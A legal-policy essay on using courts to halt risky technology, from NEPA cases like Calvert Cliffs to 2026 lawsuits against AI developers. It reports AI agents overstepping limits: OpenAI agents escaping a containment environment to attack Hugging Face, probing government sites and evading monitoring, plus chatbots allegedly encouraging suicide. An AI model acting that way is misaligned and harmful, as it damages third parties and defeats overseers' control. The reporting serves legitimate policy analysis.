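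The Atomic Energy Commission's rules required each utility to file an environmental statement, but its licensing boards could ignore the statement unless someone objected. The boards would not consider issues such as warm-water discharges in any hearing announced before March 4, 1971. The commission also accepted other agencies' environmental standards without checking whether they were adequate, and it put off reviewing plants under construction until they applied for an operating license.

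In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), the D.C. Circuit ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to revise its rules on all four challenged points. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the commission could not "sit back, like an umpire". He urged it to consider a temporary halt in construction but did not order one.

The AEC chose not to appeal and had to review dozens of plants it had already processed. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* (Davis, 2019) describes a 17-month halt in major licensing decisions that ended in May 1972. A halt that long must have begun around the start of 1971, about six months before the ruling, so the court could have caused only the last ten months. The NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024* lists four construction permits and two operating licenses for 1971, which suggests the halt began later or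 had exceptions.

Construction mostly continued after the ruling. The Resources article *Calvert Cliffs*, written soon afterward, reports that the AEC let the utility keep building at Calvert Cliffs because stopping would be expensive and continuing would do little environmental damage. The two reactors opened in 1975 and 1977. By 1973 the agency had cut the average review to less than ten months, and in 1974 it issued 23 construction permits, matching its previous record.

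The NRC's history calls the AEC's narrow reading of the Act a "major blunder" and notes that the Army Corps of Engineers, which also existed to build things, complied far more willingly. If the AEC had done the same, the plaintiffs would have had little to sue over. The NRC made a similar mistake forty years later. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit found that the agency had not properly reviewed the storage of spent nuclear fuel. According to the NRC's *CLI-14-08 Memorandum and Order*, it then suspended all final licensing decisions for two years, until it had issued a new rule.

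### The frost experiment

Some bacteria that live on plants help frost form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, altered such bacteria to stop them from doing this, and wanted to spread them on a potato field. They needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, because their university received NIH money for genetic engineering.

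In 1976 the NIH banned all releases of genetically engineered organisms, but two years later it gave its director the power to make exceptions. Its expert committee first backed the Berkeley proposal by seven votes to five, with two abstentions. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee approved it by 19 votes to none.

The plaintiffs sued in September 1983, and the experiment was due to start the following May. Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked it about a week before it was due to start, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984). He also stopped the NIH from approving any other release, which made his order the closest thing to a court-imposed pause in any of the three cases. Sirica said the court had no "desire, authority, or competence" to speculate about the hazards of genetic engineering, and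 he ruled only on whether the NIH had done the required review.

After nine months, the D.C. Circuit lifted the general ban in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985) because the NIH might still review each later experiment properly, but it kept the ban on the Berkeley experiment. Judge Wright, who had written the Calvert Cliffs opinion, found that the agency had considered the risk of the bacteria spreading in a single sentence, copied almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. The agency wrote that few bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival, but it did not discuss what the survivors might do.

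Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but complained that the plaintiffs had ignored the NIH's invitation to comment and had then delayed a "vital experiment". He thought the experiment posed no risk, since the altered bacteria closely resembled ones already living in the area. His complaint about their failure to comment is fair, but his view of the risk is less convincing, because the scientists themselves had said that their bacteria would be more stable and competitive than similar mutants.

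The Berkeley team ran its test in April 1987, days after a private company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, sprayed similar bacteria on strawberry plants. The injunction caused only part of the three-year delay, because the experiment also needed an EPA permit. Rifkin's foundation also challenged an EPA permit for altered bacteria, but the judge in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986, reported in ELR) found that the agency had followed the required procedures.

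Private companies, unlike the university, could choose whether to send their plans to the NIH for comment, and Sirica held that such voluntary reviews fell outside NEPA. The Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter, reported that in June 1985 another judge refused to block the NIH from reviewing companies' experiments.

### The collider and the problem of standing

Wagner and Sancho feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In March 2008 they sued in Hawaii to stop several federal agencies and CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, from operating it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years, but the courts never had to decide whether the collider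 was dangerous.

The plaintiffs argued that the United States should have written an environmental impact statement because it had helped to pay for the Large Hadron Collider. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world* (2009) puts the contribution at $531 million, less than 10% of the cost. The trial judge dismissed the case in September 2008. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit agreed, holding that the US government did not control the collider and that Wagner had shown no "credible threat of harm", as Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reported. The lawsuit did not delay the collider, but a breakdown after nine days of operation shut it for more than a year.

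Wagner lost partly on standing, the rule that a plaintiff in federal court must face an injury of their own. A future injury can count, but the Supreme Court said in 2013 that it must be "certainly impending". In that case, lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls to foreign contacts, and five of the nine justices thought the fear depended on too many guesses about what officials would do. The Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of injury.

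Courts are less strict with NEPA plaintiffs about how soon the harm must be expected. Under a 1992 Supreme Court decision, a person who lives beside the site of a planned dam can sue over a missing environmental impact statement even if the dam is years away and the statement might not change the plans. But they still have to show that the dam would threaten a concrete interest of their own.

A small risk can be enough to let a plaintiff sue if scientists can measure it. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenge a rule that allowed the use of a chemical that damages the ozone layer. Each person's added lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer was estimated at between 1 in 129,000 and 1 in 200,000, so two to four of the group's roughly 490,000 members could expect to develop cancer because of the rule. Nobody can make a calculation like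 that for the risk that a particle collider will create a black hole. Estimates of the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe run from almost zero to more than 50%, and they rest on experts' judgment instead of counted cases. A judge could therefore call the danger speculative even if many experts considered it likely.

State courts set their own rules on standing. The main suits against AI development rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

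### Anticipatory nuisance

Nuisance law also lets courts forbid an activity before it has harmed anyone, under the doctrine of anticipatory nuisance. Plaintiffs usually have to show that serious harm is highly probable or reasonably certain, and so near that waiting would be unsafe. Courts generally let a lawful business open if it would become a nuisance only through bad management, and wait to see how it is run.

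In one of the best-known cases, the village of Wilsonville, Illinois, sued over a chemical waste landfill above an abandoned coal mine, where experts expected the ground to sink and release the waste. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the landfill and dig up the waste, although state regulators had licensed the site. One justice argued in a separate opinion that plaintiffs should have to prove a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe.

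That sliding scale would help opponents of a technology that has a small chance of killing a great many people. A 5% chance of disaster falls far short of the "highly probable" harm that the usual test requires, but it could be enough under the justice's test if the disaster were large.

Judges are also reluctant to close a working business immediately. In 1974 a federal judge in Minnesota shut down an iron ore plant that was dumping asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. Within days, an appeals court let it reopen. The following year that court ruled, mainly under pollution statutes, that the risk justified making the company stop the dumping. It gave the company time to do so because the danger was not imminent, and the dumping continued until 1980.

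Both cases involved a particular site and a known substance, and engineers could explain how it would reach people. Someone suing an AI developer would similarly have to explain how a specific model would cause harm. The California lead paint ruling did not require the companies to have foreseen the exact route to injury, but children had already fallen ill, so nobody had to predict whether harm would happen.

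### What the Supreme Court changed in 2025

Environmental review has become a narrower basis for these suits since the 1980s. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on May 29, 2025, opponents of a planned railway in Utah argued that the agency approving it had not properly studied the extra oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. The D.C. Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* quotes the Court's description of the National Environmental Policy Act as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), judges must defer to an agency's choices about which effects to study, and the agency need not examine separate projects that the one under review might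 lead to. The Court added that a flawed impact statement does not always justify canceling the approval.

The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which welcomes the decision, notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger. The plaintiffs in the reactor and bacteria cases both won in the D.C. Circuit. Similar plaintiffs might still win today, since the AEC had refused to consider whole categories of effects and the NIH had written no assessment of the experiment. But plaintiffs who claim that an agency left a remote danger out of an otherwise thorough review now have a much weaker case.

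Congress and the White House have also reduced the possible delay. A 2023 law generally gives agencies two years to finish an impact statement and one year for an assessment. In 2025 the White House council that oversees NEPA withdrew its regulations, including one Judge Wright had relied on that treated highly uncertain or unknown risks as a reason to write a full statement.

### Which federal act would an AI training run need?

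A company needs no federal license to train a frontier model with its own money in a private data center. The collider suit suggests that a small federal contribution would not be enough to bring the training under NEPA. AI companies have let a federal center test their models under voluntary agreements, but the center cannot forbid a release. If judges followed Sirica's reasoning about companies' gene experiments, this testing would not bring the training under NEPA either.

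The data center offers more opportunities to sue. Its builder may need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands, a lease of federal land, or power from a reactor that the NRC must approve. Each of these is a federal action, so neighbors could sue over a poor review of water use, noise or wildlife. Clean Air Act permits for the gas turbines that power some data centers do not count, because Congress exempted them from NEPA.

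Such a suit might delay a building, but it would probably not make an agency study what the models trained there might do. After *Seven County*, the agency could treat those effects as too remote. Even before that, the Supreme Court had limited the Act to effects closely linked to a change in the physical environment. In 1983 it ruled that the NRC did not have to weigh neighbors' fear of restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of the 1979 accident. A company could also move the training to another data center, which a university with one potato field could not easily do.

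The best-known suits against AI development do not use NEPA. The law would become more useful to plaintiffs if Congress required a federal license to train or release a frontier model. Granting a license would be a federal action, so opponents could demand an environmental review of each license unless Congress exempted licensing from NEPA.

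## AI lawsuits over chatbots and copied books

Opponents of the particle collider could not show that it had hurt anyone, but people suing chatbot makers can point to deaths. Parents and state attorneys general blame chatbots for suicides, delusions and shootings, and authors have sued AI companies for copying their books. These suits have helped bring about safer settings for teenagers, several private settlements and a $1.5 billion payment. The companies have kept training more capable models.

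### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users chat with fictional characters. He killed himself in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. She argued that the company designed its characters to seem human and keep children talking, and released them without adequate safeguards or warnings.

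Character Technologies asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case, arguing first that the First Amendment prohibits such tort suits against media and technology companies (reproduced in George Mason University, 2026). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about design defects, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

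A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Judge Conway decided only that Garcia could try to prove her case. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling or any jury had heard the evidence.

Claims by governments continue despite the settlement. Kentucky has sued Character Technologies for a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

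### Raine and the coordinated California cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. According to The Next Web (2026), they allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and described methods of self-harm when it should have directed him to help. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had thought about suicide long before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

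Seven more suits followed in November, four over the death of a relative and three by plaintiffs who said ChatGPT had harmed their own mental health. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the case of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose parents blame GPT-4o, a model OpenAI introduced in 2024, for his mental illness and suicide.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, California's equivalent of multidistrict litigation. According to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a new judge took over and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. The Raines had the most to lose from the pause because their case was the oldest.

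The court has since appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, including Rachel Lanier, who helped win the $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube. The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* puts the number of coordinated suits at 19. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expected to be added to the group, including one by the family of Mathias Habib, who died at 15. Neither announcement mentions a trial date.

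OpenAI also faces related suits in federal court. One was filed for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His family says that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI argued that the suit should wait for a state case over the same deaths, but Judge Richard Seeborg let it proceed in April 2026 because the state case would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

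### Nine states against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, with an 83-page complaint that also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

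| | Florida, June 2026 | Eight states, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal claims | Unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict product liability, fraud, public nuisance | Mainly consumer protection law and public nuisance |
| Alleged harm | Suicides, mass shootings, addiction and weaker thinking skills | Suicides, violence, delusions, bad medical advice, hacking by AI agents |
| Money | Up to $10,000 for each willful violation, plus damages | Civil penalties and damages |
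| Orders | Stop the deceptive practices, warn of the risks, and collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent | Change how ChatGPT works, delete data, and build no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are safe |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the penalties could reach billions of dollars, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. At the maximum of $10,000 per violation, $1 billion would require 100,000 violations. A New Mexico jury found 75,000 by Meta, so penalties of that size are possible, though a judge could impose much less than the maximum.

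The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also uses OpenAI's warnings against it. In challenging ChatGPT's design, Florida argues that OpenAI and Altman have acknowledged that the product could cause human extinction, and that such dangers outweigh its benefits. This is a weak argument about the chatbot people use today, since Altman's best-known warnings concern far more powerful systems. Using such statements as evidence that a company knew of a danger also gives executives a reason to stop making them. California's lead paint rule has a similar flaw.

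The October suits cover AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, as well as chatbots. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's claim that OpenAI's conduct has created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Iowa has a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states link the agents to consumer law by arguing that OpenAI told the public its testing was adequate. This link is fairly weak, since the victims of a break-in need not be ChatGPT customers.

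The request about self-improving models comes closest to what advocates of a pause want. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, describes it as a ban on developing them unless OpenAI meets a safety condition. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the condition is proof that the models are aligned with human values. Researchers have no agreed way to prove that, so a strict order could last indefinitely. But proof that ChatGPT endangered teenagers would hardly justify an injunction against a type of research. The states would find it easier to get such a term in a settlement. Florida has since asked for a halt to new models too.

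OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for young users that many rival products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It also offered to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Meta made a similar offer after its own settlement.

### Products, speech and Section 230

Strict product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have usually refused to apply it to ideas. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by two people who needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom guide and ate poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the book's contents. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot's answers are also information, and that a user who relies on them is in the same position as a reader.

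The California plaintiffs therefore focus on ChatGPT's design. The petition to group their cases lists its lasting memory of personal details, its imitation of human empathy, its flattery and its tendency to prolong conversations. OpenAI could change any of these without deciding what ChatGPT may say about a subject. The distinction between design and speech is weaker when the answer itself caused the harm, as when a chatbot encourages someone to die. A plaintiff could still argue that a safer model would have refused, but then the design and the words are hard to separate.

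The companies' free speech defense has some support in older cases. In 1988 a California court held that the First Amendment protected the musician Ozzy Osbourne and his record company from a suit by the parents of a young man who had killed himself after listening to Osbourne's songs. But a chatbot, unlike a record, answers one person and may know that the person is in danger. That is closer to the case of Michelle Carter, whom a Massachusetts judge convicted of manslaughter in 2017 for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, largely by text message. The state's highest court held that the First Amendment did not protect her.

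Four of the California suits rely on a state law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Carter knew what she wanted, but the California plaintiffs will have trouble because they must show that people at OpenAI who may never have seen the conversation acted deliberately.

Section 230 protects companies only from liability for other people's content, and a chatbot generates its own sentences. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it does not cover what a chatbot generates. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected the Section 230 defense for chatbots. A company would have a stronger defense if its chatbot had only quoted a web page, or if the user had supplied the harmful text. Most of the plaintiffs therefore have less need than Meta's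 opponents did to avoid the law by arguing about a product's design.

### Proving what caused a death

Suicide has long been difficult for tort law because judges often treat it as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death unless the defendant could have foreseen it. Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases have an unusual advantage because a complete written record of the conversations may survive. Clarence Borel had to reconstruct decades of asbestos exposure from memory, while the Raines could read what ChatGPT had told their son. The same record helps OpenAI when the conversations include repeated advice to call a crisis line.

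Even a complete record cannot show what a user would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI counted about 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on the risk and its users died at the national rate, about 9,500 of them would still die by suicide each year. A user's suicide is therefore weak evidence against the company by itself. But if ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, about 95 more users would die each year, too few to stand out in national statistics. Each family will have to rely mainly on what the conversations contained and how they changed over time.

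Lawsuits over shootings also involve a crime committed by a third party. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Prosecutors have reviewed logs in which the suspect asked ChatGPT about weapons, timing and places on campus. OpenAI says that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument from gun makers in 2001, but a gun maker hears nothing from its customers after the sale, while OpenAI's computers process every message. The defense will be much weaker if the company's own systems flagged a user as dangerous and nobody acted.

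### What the companies changed

Both companies added protections soon after families sued them.

| Date | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds suicide-prevention messages and time reminders | Garcia's suit, the same month |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Raine's suit, a month earlier |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stops under-18s from holding open-ended chats | Conway's ruling, more suits and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
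| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages | Seven more suits in November |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The California coordination order, ten days earlier |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches a version of ChatGPT for teenagers | Florida's suit, in June |

The lawsuits are probably the best explanation for the first two changes. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued. Later changes had more causes. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, opened an inquiry into chatbots used by children, and Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to the Senate. California then passed a law on companion chatbots. The lawsuits had made both parents well known, so some of this political pressure also came from the suits, as the catalyst theory predicts.

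Character.AI made the largest change by withdrawing its main product from all minors, who were less than a tenth of its users, according to the company. That puts it near the fifth step on the scale of restraint, but only for minors, since adults can still use the characters.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was a smaller step than it looks. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and it had newer, more capable models to offer them. AI companies routinely retire old models. OpenAI had also acted against GPT-4o's flattery without a lawsuit, when it reversed an update in April 2025 after users complained.

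The new protections may not work well enough. In October 2026 Common Sense Media found that some of the protections in the teenagers' version of ChatGPT did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer a safe product for teenagers. The states also doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

### Anthropic's $1.5 billion

The largest payment has come from a dispute over books. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in August 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

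In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission. He also approved the scanning of books that Anthropic had bought. But he held that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The authors who had sued could therefore seek damages over the pirated copies, but not over the training.

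Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of others whose books Anthropic had downloaded. Copyright law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work when the infringement is willful. The final list had about 482,000 works, so damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 a book. A judge gave final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million, or about 7% of the fund, for the lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Authors and publishers will therefore keep a far larger share of the money than asbestos claimants did.

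Anthropic had to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two pirate libraries covered by the deal, and any copies it had made of them. It did not have to delete or retrain any model. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no license for future training, and authors can still sue if Claude reproduces their work. But under Alsup's ruling, the company needs no license to train on a book it has bought. At $20 each, the 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million. Any developer that knows about the ruling will buy its books, which barely limits how much it can train.

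Anthropic could easily afford the payment. Days before announcing the settlement, it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement cost about 0.8% of that valuation and belongs on the first step of the scale of restraint.

Copyright could still limit training in other cases. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court wrote that training on books without permission would often be illegal, because a model could flood the market with competing works. He still ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not presented enough evidence of that harm. Authors with enough evidence could ask for an injunction against the training itself, which would cost a developer much more than replacing pirated files with purchased books.

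## AI lawsuits that seek to stop or slow development

Anthropic could settle with authors and keep training models, and OpenAI could respond to grieving families by adding parental controls. But in autumn 2026, two state attorneys general and a group of nonprofits asked courts to intervene in how companies build their most capable models. None has yet obtained an order. OpenAI did pause training that September, but before Florida asked a judge to stop it.

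| | Florida | Nonprofits | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | September 28, within its June suit | November 12 | November 16 |
| Court | Highlands County, Florida | San Francisco | San Francisco |
| Defendants | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies | OpenAI |
| Legal basis | Unfair and deceptive trade practices | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance and Unfair Competition Law |
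| Main order sought | No new models without safeguards that a third party approves | No further development of the most advanced models | An end to the danger from unsafe testing, plus civil penalties |

### The Hugging Face incident

All three cases rely on an event in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents escaped a research environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

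The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI on August 4. They objected that the company had run an agent without the filters it uses on public models and had not confirmed that the test environment was isolated. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena later that month. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

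These plaintiffs can point to the incident as an injury that has already happened. OpenAI was also running the agents itself, so unlike the gun makers, it cannot blame a customer.

### Florida's motion

Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court because the federal court had no jurisdiction over the state's consumer protection claims, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). On September 28 the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until trial.

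Uthmeier wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails" (motion quoted in Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). He also wants the court to make OpenAI keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop misrepresenting the chatbot's safety, and prevent it from prolonging conversations or using human-like first-person language (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

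The state's lawyers cite the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, including attempts to hack US government websites. They also argue in the motion that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" by calling for a slowdown, and that the company has therefore in effect consented.

That argument is clever but overstated. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Florida's order would stop OpenAI while its rivals kept going, and an executive can sincerely want a coordinated pause but oppose an order like that.

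Digital Policy Alert, which tracks court and regulatory action, still listed the motion as under deliberation in mid-November (*Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, 2026).

### OpenAI's pause in training

OpenAI announced its training pause on Friday, September 25, three days before Florida filed its motion, so the motion did not cause the pause. Wheatley (2026), in *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*, quotes the company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying in reply to the motion, "On Friday, we announced we've paused training our most capable models". He added that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards.

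| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI halts training for the first time, after the Hugging Face attack |
| August 18 | OpenAI explains why it is slowing development |
| About September 20 | The second pause begins |
| September 25 | OpenAI announces the second pause |
| September 28 | Florida files its motion; OpenAI mentions the pause in reply and holds back a new model |
| October 1 | Training resumes |
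| October 23 | OpenAI announces that training has resumed |

The start date of the second pause is the least certain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, so it began around September 20.

Accounts of why OpenAI paused training differ slightly. In October, OpenAI said it had stopped after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. But on September 26, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the announcement to OpenAI's disclosure hours earlier that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. Both accounts can be true, since the model's internet access in September probably caused the pause, and the disclosure may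 explain why OpenAI announced it that day.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, attributes the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules class as "Critical". Neither reason involves a lawsuit. Legal pressure may have contributed, since Florida's lawsuit had been under way for almost four months and other states were demanding answers. But OpenAI had also halted training in July, before the states wrote to it, and the incidents are enough to explain both pauses.

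On the day of Florida's motion, OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company attributed the decision to concerns its own researchers had raised.

OpenAI resumed training three days after Florida filed, while the motion was still pending. By then, it had barred internet access for the training of its frontier models, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed both internal use of its most advanced models and reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores.

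OpenAI therefore itself decided when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. Under Florida's motion, someone else would decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Some evidence suggests that an outside check would help. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in an internal OpenAI system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, Reuters reported. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

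### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

The nonprofits want much more than Florida does. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer organization Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI accuse all five developers of the same conduct. They allege that the companies keep increasing the abilities of systems they do not understand, knowing that no reliable method exists to control them, and they write that "Defendants must be stopped."

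According to Claims Journal, the groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They are seeking an order rather than damages, which they could not collect under the statute. Such an order is the sixth step on the scale of restraint, an end to developing products of that kind. It would bind five rivals at once, so none of them would lose customers to the other four, whereas Smith & Wesson lost customers when it signed its agreement alone.

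The statute covers practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and each category raises a different problem. An unlawful practice must break some other law. The nonprofits say that AI systems are already "autonomously breaking the law", and the intrusions they describe look like computer crimes. But the main state and federal hacking laws apply to people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission. If an AI agent broke in without anyone at the company knowing, the company can argue that no person had the required intent. Prosecutors and judges have hardly begun to address that question.

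A practice can be unfair without breaking another law. Some California courts weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others require a link to a policy the legislature has already adopted. The first approach suits the nonprofits better, although a judge who uses it would also have to weigh the benefits of AI. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and it is hard to accuse companies of hiding the danger of their technology when they publicize that danger themselves.

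The case is also stronger against some defendants than others. The four intrusions described at the start of the complaint involve models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, and include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. In the same pages, the nonprofits quote Google, Meta and SpaceX only on what AI might do in the future. A judge could reasonably restrain the two companies whose agents have escaped control and decline to restrain the others.

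### California's narrower claim

California sued four days later, naming only OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state says OpenAI removed safeguards for these experiments, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and told the public all along that it tested its models securely. OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

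The state asks for an injunction, civil penalties and the abatement of a public nuisance. In the complaint, Bonta's lawyers say that AI could speed up scientific discovery and economic growth if companies develop it safely, and they object only to how OpenAI developed it. That probably makes their case the strongest of the three, but also the least likely to stop development. If a court finds that the danger came from a badly sealed test environment, the obvious remedy is to require OpenAI to seal it properly.

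California's Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so counting each of 80 losses of control as one violation would yield at most $200,000. The state would do better to count the people whom OpenAI's assurances misled. California courts have allowed this sort of counting. In 2022 an appeals court approved $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for about 242,000 misleading communications about pelvic implants, at $1,250 each.

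California gives defendants 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so no formal answer was due in either San Francisco suit before mid-December.

### Lost money or property

An attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. Private plaintiffs could once do the same on behalf of the public, but in 2004 California's voters limited the right to people who have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. The nonprofits must meet that test before a judge will consider the rest of their case.

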